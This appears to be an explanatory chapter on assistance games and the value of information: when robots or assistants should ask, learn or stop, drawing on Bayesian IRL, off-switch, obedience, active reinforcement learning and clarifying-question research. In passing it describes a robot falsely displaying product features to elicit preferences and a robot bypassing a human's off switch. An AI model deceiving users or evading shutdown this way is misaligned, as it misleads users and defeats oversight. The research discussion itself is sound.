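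A robot with private information may need to hide some information from the user to convey what it knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the robot knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. She can then pick any version she sees.

Emmons and colleagues consider the robot's whole strategy to explain why she would apparently do worse with the full list, despite the rule that more information never hurts. If she knows that the robot removes incompatible versions, she can learn from the shorter list which versions will work, which she couldn't learn from the full list. If the robot removed versions at random, a shorter list would only give her less information. Emmons and colleagues prove that some best pair of strategies never withholds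 information when the robot's whole strategy is taken into account. If the robot can talk to her freely, it doesn't need to edit the list.

They also find that the robot can have a reason to interfere with what the user sees in order to learn her preferences. In one example, she is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer has a graphics processor or an ordinary one, and a little about who made the chip. Both available computers have ordinary processors, so her choice will reveal only the weaker preference. If the robot falsely displays one of them as having a graphics processor, her choice will reveal the stronger preference, which will help the robot schedule her later jobs. This incentive disappears if she can tell the robot what she prefers.

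Human error can provide another reason. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. She can learn which setting is better from a short summary, or read the full manual and also learn by how much. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she makes more mistakes when she learns that little is at stake. The manual is better if her choices are much noisier. With β = 5 (0.2 in Emmons and colleagues' notation, which uses the inverse), she averages 2.76 with the summary and 3.08 with the manual.

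Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulation. A user chose among five products, each with one quality she could see and another that only the robot might know. The robot could hide products from her, which steered her away from bad ones but also kept her from using what she knew about them. When the robot had no private information, every product it hid reduced the payoff. The more it knew, the more products it did best to hide. When the user chose almost at random, the robot did best by leaving her only one product.

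## Why does an uncertain machine with nothing left to learn act as if it were certain?

Suppose the drinks robot's user has moved to a remote research station. Every month the robot sends her a packet of coffee or a packet of tea, and it never gets any feedback. It is still only 70% sure that she prefers coffee, so it will send coffee every month for as long as she stays there. A robot that knew for certain that coffee is worth 0.7 to her and tea 0.3 would do the same.

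### Only the average reward counts

The same holds for tasks of any length and complexity. Let h be one complete course of events from now on, G(h, θ) the total reward it brings if the truth is θ, and b(θ) the robot's belief. The expected return of a policy π is

Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_h P(h | π, θ) G(h, θ)

Now suppose that, once we know what the robot does, θ makes no difference to what happens. Then P(h | π, θ) is simply P(h | π), and we can swap the two sums:

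Σ_h P(h | π) [ Σ_θ b(θ) G(h, θ) ]

The part in brackets is the total reward of h under the average reward function, R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a, θ), because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. So every policy has the return it would have if R̄ were known to be the true reward function. A robot that is unsure of θ therefore ranks all policies the same way as one that is certain of R̄, and chooses the same policy.

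Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved a version of this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their robot watches an expert, forms a belief about the expert's reward function and then picks a policy. For a fixed policy, the long-run value of each state is given by (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, the term that appeared in Ng and Russell's condition. This value is linear in R, so its average over the belief is (I − γP_π)⁻¹ times the mean R. The best policy is therefore the optimal one for the mean reward function. They valued the result because it replaces a difficult search over policies with an ordinary planning problem. The result applies because their robot has seen all its demonstrations before it starts to act.

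The average reward function need not match the tastes of anyone the robot thinks possible. Suppose the robot could send a mixed box, worth 0.9 to her whichever drink she prefers. On average coffee is worth 0.7, tea 0.3 and the box 0.9, so the robot sends the box, although a coffee drinker and a tea drinker would each rather have a packet of their own drink. The robot hedges because it is uncertain. But a robot that knew these averages were her actual values would send the box too, and when nothing more can be learned, neither robot has any reason to ask what she prefers.

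### How one informative observation breaks the equivalence

Bring the user back to the next room, where she calls out what she wants and the robot hears the right word 90% of the time. Consider the policy of bringing whatever the robot hears. It brings coffee 66% of the time and tea 34% of the time, so under the average reward function it would be worth

0.66 × 0.7 + 0.34 × 0.3 = 0.56

Under the average reward function, acting on what the robot hears has an expected return of 0.56, which is worse than always bringing coffee. The real expected return is 0.9, because the robot tends to hear "tea" when she wants tea, and the average reward function leaves out this correlation. The 0.56 figure would be correct if the voice came from a radio that happened to say "coffee" 66% of the time.

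The equivalence fails only for policies that respond to the word. Always bringing coffee, which ignores the word, is worth 0.7 on either calculation. Once the robot has heard the word, if no more are coming, the equivalence holds again with a new average. After hearing "coffee", the robot acts as if it were certain that coffee is worth 0.95 to her and tea 0.05.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the equivalence as well known, and point out that it assumes the agent can't learn more about its reward function. An off switch controlled by a human violates that assumption. The action in the earlier example is worth +2 with probability 0.75 and −2 otherwise, for an average of 1. A human who judges perfectly allows it 75% of the time. A robot that had replaced its belief with the average would value deferring to her at 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, less than the 1 it expects from acting immediately, so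 it would bypass her. The correct value of deferring is the 1.5 calculated earlier, because she allows the action exactly when it is worth 2.

The switch also shows why the proof has to cover everything that happens, not just what the robot observes. If the human could cancel the robot's action unnoticed after the robot had left the room, the robot would learn nothing from her. But the outcome would still depend on θ, and leaving her able to cancel would still be worth 1.5.

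### Four ways the incentive ends

A robot can lose its reason to learn in four different ways, and the drinks example has a version of each.

| What has happened | Belief in coffee | Expected information gain from the next observation (bits) | Value of the next observation | Value of knowing θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The belief has settled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What remains is unidentifiable | 0.955 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
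| What remains would change no decision | 0.955 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.045 |
| The channel has closed | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The robot's belief settles once it has heard so many words through the door that no word it is likely to hear would change that belief. If the belief is correct, the human loses nothing, because the robot already does what she would tell it to do.

The remaining uncertainty is unidentifiable when the surviving explanations predict the same behaviour, because observing more of that behaviour cannot distinguish them. This is why the robot's belief levelled off at 0.955, however long it watched, when it allowed a 10% chance that she tends to pick the drink she likes less.

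The value of information is also zero when the robot could still learn something but it would not change any decision. After a single 90% accurate "coffee", the robot's belief has risen from 0.7 to 0.955. A second "coffee" would raise it above 0.99, and "tea" would return it to 0.7. The robot pours coffee in both cases, so the next word alone is worth zero, even though the robot expects to gain 0.11 bits from it.

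Unlike the unidentifiable remainder, this uncertainty would shrink with more evidence. The next two words together are worth 0.027, because hearing "tea" twice would change the robot's choice. A new option can also restore the incentive to learn. If the robot can bring the tray with both drinks, worth 0.9 to her either way, then hearing "tea" once would make it switch from coffee to the tray, so a single word is again worth something (coincidentally, also 0.027). The tray made information less valuable earlier, when the robot had no evidence beyond its initial 70%, but makes it more valuable here because it gives the robot a better choice when it is moderately uncertain.

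The channel has closed when helpful evidence exists but can't reach the robot, as with the user at the research station. This is the worst of the four cases for her. The robot is as unsure as ever, and learning the truth would be worth 0.3 a month, yet it acts the same way every time.

So a robot that has stopped asking may know what the person wants or know very little about it, and its behaviour alone does not show which.

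### Does uncertainty make a machine careful, or the prospect of learning?

Michael Cohen, who works on the theory of reinforcement learning, drew a lesson from the equivalence in a short forum post, *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*. (The forum dates the post to March 2023, but its comments are from about 2019, and a review of alignment work from 2018–19 already mentions it.) He argued that uncertainty about its goal does not by itself make a machine act conservatively. If the machine expects no observation to change its belief, it will act on the average of all the goals it considers possible, however uncertain it is. Many people find it intuitive that an uncertain machine will be conservative until it has a better idea of its goal. Cohen suggested that this intuition is really about expected information gain, and that anyone with a safety proposal built on uncertainty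 should try substituting that term.

In the post, expected information gain at time t is the average, over what the machine might see in the next m steps, of

KL( belief at time t + m ‖ belief at time t )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the second distribution approximates the first. Averaged in this way, it equals the expected fall in uncertainty in the tables above.

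A reader of *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* doubted that a machine would hold back unless it had some deeper goal of discovering its own goal. Another commenter replied that it doesn't need one. If the machine is scored on a goal drawn from its prior, and some observations are evidence about which goal that is, then learning is useful because it helps the machine score well.

Cohen's correction is right but incomplete, because the question about mugs showed that not all information is worth having. A robot has a reason to hold back and learn only if what it learns could change a decision. Researchers who study exploration, the problem of when a learning machine should try something new, have faced the same issue. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a measure similar to information gain that also accounts for the rewards at stake, based on how far the value of the best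 policy is likely to be from what the machine expects.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that a distribution over reward functions matters only while there is something left to learn. Shah still preferred to talk about uncertainty, because that is what a programmer would change in the code.

### How fast does the learning run out?

The post ends with the bad news that expected information gain, in Cohen's words, "goes to 0 pretty fast", at least on-policy, meaning for the actions the machine actually takes.

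When θ has a limited number of possible values, the expected information gain from each word must shrink towards zero. The robot starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the drinks, so it can't expect to gain more than 0.88 bits in total, however long it listens. At the start, it expects to gain 0.46 bits from the first word, 0.19 from the second and 0.11 from the third. An endless series of such gains can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero.

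Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) use this reasoning in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Their agent, Inq, doesn't know which environment it is in and treats every computable one as possible. It mostly pursues reward, but sometimes follows an "expedition", a plan of one or more steps chosen to teach it as much as possible. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore, up to a cap. Its starting belief has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that its probability of exploring falls to zero with probability 1. Inq learns about its environment, not anyone's preferences, but the entropy argument also applies to θ.

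Shah asked where "pretty fast" came from, since the theorem Cohen had linked concerned the limit and gave no rate. Cohen conceded that it didn't show the rate, but believed that the gains add up to a finite total. That would make them o(1/t), so they would eventually become negligible compared with 1/t.

A finite total gain doesn't imply that the gain at step t becomes negligible compared with 1/t. Suppose the robot learns something only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and gains 1/t at each of those steps. The total is finite (about 1.6), but the gain keeps returning to exactly 1/t. The inference is valid if the gains never increase from one step to the next, but human behaviour doesn't guarantee this. A person may reveal nothing new about what she wants for ten years, then reveal something when she redecorates her kitchen.

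The starting assumption can also fail if θ is a set of continuous weights, because no finite number of bits specifies it exactly. In ordinary statistical models of this kind, the total information keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of observations, so the gain from the t-th observation is roughly proportional to 1/t. The gain still goes to zero, but more slowly than Cohen believed.

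The finite total limits how often the robot can expect to learn a lot. With 0.88 bits to learn, it will on average meet fewer than nine occasions on which it expects to gain 0.1 bits or more. It may meet them in the first week or over twenty years.

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) prove a bound on how often a machine consults a person. At the start of each episode, their agent either acts on its own best model of the world or hands control to a human mentor for the whole episode. The probability of calling the mentor is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from the call, up to a maximum of 1. The expected gain in an episode is at least the probability of calling multiplied by the expected gain from a call, so it is at least proportional to the square of that probability. Since the total gain is finite, so is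 the sum of the squared probabilities. They take this to mean that the probability of calling falls faster than 1/√i, where i is the number of the episode, though, as before, this strictly requires the probability to decline steadily. The value of 1/√i is 10% at the hundredth episode and 1% at the ten-thousandth.

They present the decline as good news. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, if its starting belief gives some probability to both the true world and the mentor's true policy. The designers could then dismiss the mentor, who shows the agent how to act, but doing so would remove any guarantee that the agent keeps improving. A separate human operator would still judge the results and type in the agent's reward at every step.

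Cohen concluded from the exchange with Shah that a machine should already have a good grasp of what people want by the time it has stopped learning much. Shah thought even this condition could be relaxed, because a household robot that never works out the ideal cleaning schedule is fine as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

### Obedience that declines with learning

The same process affects how often a robot obeys. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order in every round and may follow it or do something else. The orders keep coming whatever the robot does, so it never has to give anything up to learn. They prove that its best policy is to do whatever is optimal for its average estimate of θ, given all the orders so far. This is the average-reward equivalence, reapplied in each round.

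Suppose the drinks robot's user orders a drink every morning. Her preference stays the same, but she is noisily rational with β = 0.5, so she names the drink she prefers 88% of the time. The right drink is worth 1, and a robot that always obeys gets 0.88 on average.

| Morning | Probability that the robot follows the order | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 89.5% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 0.96 |
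| Much later | 88% | 1.00 |

On the first morning the robot obeys whatever she says, because her order is better evidence than its own 70% guess that she prefers coffee. On the second morning it disobeys if she asked for coffee the first time and now asks for tea, because the two orders cancel out and it goes back to its initial guess. Eventually it knows her taste and follows an order only when she names the right drink, which it would have brought without being told.

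Milli and colleagues prove that this happens for any robot whose estimate of θ converges to the truth. The robot's probability of obeying approaches the human's probability of giving an optimal order, assuming the robot follows her order when it ties for best. The reward it gains over blind obedience rises to the most that anyone could gain by correcting her mistakes.

If she never makes a mistake, the robot's obedience doesn't decline. Her latest order is the best choice under every value of θ still consistent with her past orders, so it is also the best choice on average. A robot that is unsure of her preferences therefore does exactly what she says, just as one that knew them would. Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot is blindly obedient if and only if she is perfectly rational.

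They also simulated the process with ten possible actions per round, each described by ten features. They drew the features and the human's weights on them from standard normal distributions, and set β to 2. The robot used the single value of θ that best explained the orders, not the average, because the average takes a lot of computation in complex settings. Its obedience fell over time until it followed only the optimal orders, while its advantage over blind obedience rose to the maximum. When the human made more errors, the final advantage was larger because there were more mistakes to correct, but the robot took longer to reach it because her orders were weaker evidence.

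In these simulations the human benefits as the robot becomes less obedient, because the robot learns θ using an accurate model of how she gives orders. Nearly all the orders it ignores late in the simulations are ones she would have regretted if it had carried them out.

### Learning first and acting afterwards

The user at the research station is a contrived case, but researchers have often deliberately stopped a machine from learning more about what people want by splitting the work into two phases. The machine learns a reward function from people, the designers freeze it, and the machine then learns to maximise it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* recalls a naive alignment strategy of this type from the 2010s, which was to infer a reward function for human values from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise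 it. The assistance game, in which the human and the robot act at the same time, was partly a response to the problems people saw in that plan.

One drawback is that people have to give their feedback too early. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) observe in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when the human is least sure what the machine needs to know. Suppose the drinks robot hears one 90% accurate word during training, and its designers then freeze what it has learned. It will get the drink right 90% of the time on average, however long it runs. If it hears one such word every morning instead, its average is 90% on the first morning, 94% on the second and 97% on the third, and it approaches 100%.

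A robot that knows it will learn more can also plan around it. If the user is out until ten, the robot can boil the water now, because both drinks need it, and leave the choice until she is back. A robot that must finish learning before it acts has to choose a drink before boiling the water. Rohin Shah, Pedro Freire and colleagues argued for merging learning and acting in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) adds that an assistant which learns while it helps can reduce its uncertainty about a person's goals and biases only where its decisions depend on them.

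Designers might try to make a frozen reward model safer by making it uncertain, for example by training twenty reward models on different samples of human feedback and having the machine maximise the average score. That machine would hedge between the twenty, but because of the equivalence it would have no more reason to consult anyone than if it had been given a single model. To change that, the designers must either let it see later evidence about which model is right or have it maximise something other than the average.

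Language models mostly learn in two phases. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model first learns to predict which of a language model's answers people will choose, and the language model then trains to score well on the reward model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners penalised for straying from a "base policy", a model trained purely to predict text. The penalty makes such a model more conservative, but it is a known term in the reward and does not depend on the model's uncertainty about what people want. Cohen and colleagues also argue that the penalty can fail to restrain the model.

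After training, a language model with fixed weights can still infer what its user wants from the conversation, but people's judgments can no longer shape its reward.

In April 2025, assistance games were still the alternative to standard practice. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasted them with RLHF and with coding tools such as Copilot, which predict what the user will type next instead of complementing the user's work. It trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The human sees a transparent blueprint of the house and the assistant doesn't, so every block she places is evidence about the goal, and the assistant has a reason to watch her for as long as they are building.

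Even here, training fixes part of what the assistant might have learned. The assistant can learn during a session which house she wants, but to interpret her blocks it relies on a model of how people build that it acquired before the session. *AssistanceZero* leaves open how to obtain a good model. Simulated humans trained to maximise the reward predicted real people's actions poorly and finished houses faster than real people did. Simulated humans trained to imitate people predicted their actions better, but small errors accumulated and they built less of the house than real people do.

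## When should a machine stop asking, and do present assistants stop at the right point?

A robot can watch someone place blocks without disturbing her, but asking her a question takes up her time and attention. A robot that shares her reward should therefore ask only while the expected value of the answer exceeds the value of the time and attention she gives up.

Suppose each question lowers the robot's reward by 0.05, the robot hears the answer correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. At its initial 70% belief in coffee, an answer is worth 0.2, which is more than 0.05, so it asks. If it hears "coffee", its belief in coffee rises to 95.5%, one more answer would be worth nothing, and it makes coffee. If it hears "tea", its belief in tea is only 79%, one more answer is worth 0.106, and it asks again. A robot that follows this rule asks about 1.5 questions on average and gets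 the drink right 96% of the time. Its average reward after these deductions is 0.89, compared with 0.85 if it always asks once and 0.70 if it never asks.

### Looking further than the next question

The rule doesn't define the value of an answer. Suppose the robot counts only how much the next answer would improve its choice of drink. It then stops at 95.5%, however small the penalty for asking, even though the next two answers together are worth 0.027. It could instead ask once, stop if it hears "coffee", and ask again only if it hears "tea", which happens 13.6% of the time. This plan takes 1.14 questions on average, so asking is worthwhile at any penalty below 0.024 per question. If the robot can keep asking for as long as that is worthwhile, the limit rises to about 0.029.

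At a cost of 0.02, a robot that looks only one question ahead stops too early and loses 0.013 on average. That loss is small for a cup of coffee but could be large for a medical treatment.

The exact rule has to include the questions the robot might ask later. Let b be its belief, c(q) the cost of question q, and b_z its belief after answer z. The most it can expect to achieve is

V(b) = max{ max_a E_b[R(a, θ)], max_q ( −c(q) + Σ_z P(z | b, q) V(b_z) ) }

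The robot should stop asking when the first term, the value of acting now, is at least as large as the second, the value of asking the best question. V appears on both sides because a question's value depends on what the robot does after the answer, and it may ask another question. Looking only one question ahead means replacing V(b_z) with the reward for acting immediately after the answer.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

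Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described a general form of this problem in 1984, showing that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Free information never has negative value, so any useful information must have increasing returns over some range under those conditions, as Chade and Schlee point out in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (2000). In the drinks example, accuracy is worth nothing up to 70%, then 0.01 for each further percentage point.

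*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) gives the usual explanation, the flat stretch from the drinks example. When a robot has a limited number of actions, a small change in its belief usually doesn't change which action is best. A robot at exactly even odds between coffee and tea is an exception, because any signal better than a coin toss makes one drink the better choice.

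Giving the robot more actions only reduces the effect. With the coffee-strength dial, a 65% accurate signal was worth 0.016. A 57.5% accurate signal, which has half that advantage over a coin toss, is worth a quarter as much, 0.004. So even a small drawback to asking each question can outweigh the value of a weak answer.

The result also depends on how we measure the amount of information. A 70% accurate answer and a perfectly reliable answer that comes only 11% of the time both carry 0.10 bits on average, but the first is worth nothing to the drinks robot and the second is worth 0.034. Whitmeyer proves that if information always arrives in the form most useful for the decision, its value has no increasing returns and even the first small amount is worth something. If it arrives in the least useful form, the first small amount is worth nothing from almost any starting belief. A robot may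 therefore do better with a question that people often leave unanswered but sometimes answer clearly than with one that always gets a vague reply.

### Interviews about preferences

Researchers were using the value of information to choose questions well before anyone studied assistance games. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, worked on advice about prenatal testing. Two tests could detect Down's syndrome early in pregnancy, but both raised the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate one raised it more. The right choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about these outcomes, yet doctors were recommending testing to every woman over 35. There were more than 70 possible outcomes, and an interview covering them all would have been far too long for patients to sit through.

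Their program starts with a belief about her preferences, which could come from a database of earlier patients. It then asks whichever question has the highest value looking one step ahead, updates its belief and repeats. Each question offers her a choice between some outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes at stated odds. They show that if her feelings about different outcomes are independent, the most valuable odds to ask about are always ones at which two courses of action would tie, because her answer shows which side of the tie she is on. Such a tie is the kink in the V-shaped graph for the drinks.

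The program stops asking when the expected loss from its current recommendation, compared with the best option for her, falls below a preset threshold. This loss is the value of knowing θ exactly, which for the drinks robot at 95.5% is 0.045. With a threshold of 0.01, the robot would keep asking and so avoid stopping too early. But the threshold doesn't depend on the burden of a question or on whether more questions can help. If her answers can't reduce the remaining uncertainty, the expected loss stays at 0.045 and the robot never stops.

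Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, proposed planning the whole interview instead, because a program that looks only one question ahead can stop too early. The paper treats the interview as a sequential decision problem, as in the equation for V(b). The hidden state is the person's preferences, each question has a cost, and making a decision ends the process. The preferences and the odds in the gambles are both continuous, so standard methods can't solve the problem exactly. Boutilier's method computes an approximate solution in advance for many possible beliefs, so the program can choose questions quickly during the interview.

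### Paying to see the reward

Sometimes a machine can act without asking anyone but has to pay to find out how well it did. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but having doctors judge the result costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost equally good, and the researchers must decide whether to continue the trial.

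Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied this type of problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning*. At every step, the machine chooses an action and whether to see its reward. Seeing the reward deducts a fixed amount from the machine's total, but the reward counts towards that total either way.

In the simplest version, the machine repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown average reward. The best plan is to ask about the rewards for a while and then stop for good. If asking isn't worth it now, it won't be worth it in the next round either, because the machine will know no more and will have fewer rounds left to use what it learns.

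Working out when to stop is much harder, because an exact calculation has to consider every record of successes and failures the machine might accumulate. With K options and n rounds, the number of cases grows as n^(2K), which is 10^48 for six options and 10,000 rounds.

The usual shortcuts for exploration fail here. In Thompson sampling, the machine draws a possible set of rewards at random from its beliefs and acts as if they were the true ones. A machine that knew the rewards would have no reason to give anything up to see them, so a machine using Thompson sampling never does. Looking one step ahead fails too, because one more observation rarely changes which option looks best.

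Krueger and colleagues' alternative compares the cost of changing the machine's mind with what a mistake would cost. The machine estimates m, how many observations in a row it would take to bring the second-best option level with the best, and L, its expected total loss if it commits to the apparent best now. It pays the price c if

c × m < α × L

where α is a constant to be tuned. For the drinks robot at 95.5%, two answers could change its mind and the expected loss is 0.045. With α = 1, it would ask if a question cost less than 0.023, which is fairly close to the exact limit of 0.029. In tests with 10,000 rounds, this heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable than the others when the price changed.

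In tasks with several steps, a machine that pays to see rewards can also save money by choosing which ones to look at. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing what that position is worth can't improve anyone's play. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a maze with one long corridor leading to a single fork. Methods that estimated the value of seeing each reward separately did best, because they didn't pay for rewards in the corridor. The same methods paid too often in another task, a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. Simulating whole payment schedules and picking one worked better there. When the price was high, never paying did remarkably well.

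Schulze and Evans tried to get closer to the exact answer by simulating many possible futures. An existing search method almost never paid for information, even when it clearly should have. The machine in its simulations made poor use of the information, so paying looked wasteful. Their version, BAMCP++, lets the simulated machine learn as it goes. It came close to the best possible result when choosing between two options over more than 15 rounds. But with exactly 15 rounds, it still wrongly rated not paying as the better choice in the first round, even after simulating 100,000 futures.

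They compared it with the mind-changing heuristic and with a simple rule of asking the first N times the machine takes each action in each state. In the "late fork" tasks, the machine has a choice only near the end of an episode. In the "early fork" tasks, it chooses at the start, so all the later rewards matter.

| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | Pay the first N times |
|---|---|---|---|
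| 25 random environments | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Early fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

The figures are average total rewards after subtracting payments, and the fork rows are for the larger version of each fork. BAMCP++ scored higher in the random environments and over 30 episodes, but the simple rule scored higher over 50. A longer task has far more possible futures, and BAMCP++ had the same number of simulations to cover them. The simple rule also had time to earn back its payments for useless observations. Schulze and Evans acknowledge that their tasks favoured the simple rule, because all the rewards were about equally noisy and one value of N suited them all. The mind-changing heuristic needed retuning for each type of task.

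### Choosing questions by information gain

Many robots avoid these calculations by asking whichever question will teach them most about θ. This method ignores the reward at stake, as the question about mugs showed, but it is easier to compute and makes it simpler to decide when to stop.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied robots that show a person two movements and ask which she prefers. A popular method at the time, volume removal, picked the question expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. Suppose a robot is learning how fast she wants it to move, and starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal may have it ask her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which few people could tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by the method's own measure, no question scores higher than one that shows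 her the same movement twice. This is because the method favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, and a choice between identical movements is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Expected information gain corrects this by subtracting the part of the unpredictability that comes from the human:

information gain = H(answer) − E_θ[ H(answer | θ) ]

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the robot is of her answer, and the second is how unsure it would still be if it knew θ. If the two movements are identical, both terms are one bit and the gain is zero. The gain is high when the robot can't predict her answer but she would find it easy to give.

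In simulations of four robot tasks, robots that chose questions by information gain learned faster than those that used volume removal, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods on 15 people in simulated driving and throwing tasks and on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they were also less likely to find the options impossible to tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. The researchers didn't compare preferences for the learned behaviour with the real arm.

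Their robot subtracts a cost from each question's information gain and stops when the result is negative for every question. They present a proof that this rule is optimal, so the robot never has to look more than one question ahead. They argue that answers overlap in what they reveal, so several questions together can't yield more bits than the sum of what each would yield alone. Several questions together can, however, add more reward than the sum of what each would add alone, as the two answers at 95.5% showed.

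But the proof considers only lists of questions fixed in advance, and a robot can choose its second question after hearing the first answer. At 95.5% belief in coffee, one answer yields 0.11 bits on average. If each question carries a penalty equivalent to 0.12 bits, the robot should stop according to the theorem. But if it asks once, and again only if it hears "tea", it gains 0.17 bits on average for an average penalty of 0.14. An unexpected answer makes the robot less sure, which makes the next question more informative. A robot that looks only one question ahead can therefore stop too early, even when its only objective is to gain information.

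The robot also needs a way to weigh bits of information against the person's time. In their main test of stopping, Bıyık and colleagues used 100 simulated users to set the basic penalty for asking a question, choosing a value at which learning had roughly levelled off. With 100 new simulated users, the robot then stopped close to the point that maximised information gained minus the penalties for asking. This doesn't measure how well the robot would have served anyone afterwards, and they did not include the stopping rule in their study with people.

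A robot can ask fewer questions if it first learns what it can from demonstrations. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields the most information. A person's choice between two movements provides at most one bit, but the robot can choose which movements to compare based on what the demonstrations left unclear.

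### Asking now or being corrected later

Language-model assistants face the same decision whenever a request is ambiguous. In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues introduced REVOIR, an assistant that values a question by its effect on the final result. For ambiguous factual questions, it keeps five weighted guesses about what the user means and drafts five possible clarifying questions. For each clarifying question, it simulates the user's reply under every guess, updates the weights, and estimates how good its response would then be. After subtracting a penalty for the burden on the user, it compares the best question with responding immediately.

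What most distinguishes REVOIR from earlier assistants is that it also considers what happens if it responds and gets it wrong. Often the user will simply correct it, and her correction is as informative as an answer. When she can do this, the comparison is between

asking: expected reward after her answer − cost of the question and answer

acting: expected reward now + P(correction) × (expected reward after it − cost of correcting)

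Suppose the drinks robot always hears correctly, the right drink is worth 1, a question subtracts 0.1, and having to send back the wrong drink subtracts 0.2. Asking yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Making coffee straight away yields 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94, so the robot shouldn't ask. If it did, she would have to answer every time, whereas she has to correct it only when it is wrong. Asking becomes better once a correction subtracts more than a third of the drink's value, and much better if she can't correct the robot at all, as when it is about to delete her files for good.

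Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on questions with several meanings, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. A language model played a user with one meaning in mind, and another model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The word budget is the number of words the user can read and write before REVOIR starts to apply a penalty.

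| Method | Questions (no corrections possible) | Score | Questions plus corrections (corrections possible) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Majority vote of 20 reasoning runs | 5.6 | 0.564 | 7.2 | 0.552 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information gain minus cost, best budget | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
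| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

The majority vote beat REVOIR when the user couldn't correct the assistant, although it processed more than three times as much text. When she could, choosing questions by information gain beat REVOIR. But REVOIR scored nearly as well while interrupting her much less. A model that the researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions did worse than answering at once when corrections weren't possible. All these differences are small, partly because the scale is narrow. The same model scored only 0.619 when it saw the correct answer and just had to reword it.

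At every word budget, REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct it, which is the clearest sign that it makes sensible trade-offs. The ordinary reasoning agent asked more questions when the user could correct it, 4.5 instead of 3.8.

### Preferences in the kitchen

The other test, ADAPT, simulates a kitchen in which an assistant prepares breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of these preferences that the assistant satisfies. All the methods used the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and the figures for the methods other than REVOIR come from Patel and colleagues (2025), who created the benchmark. The table gives results for users whose preferences the assistant had not seen in training or examples.

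| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, guessing whole sets of preferences | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, tracking each preference separately | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| The same, with other users' preferences as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

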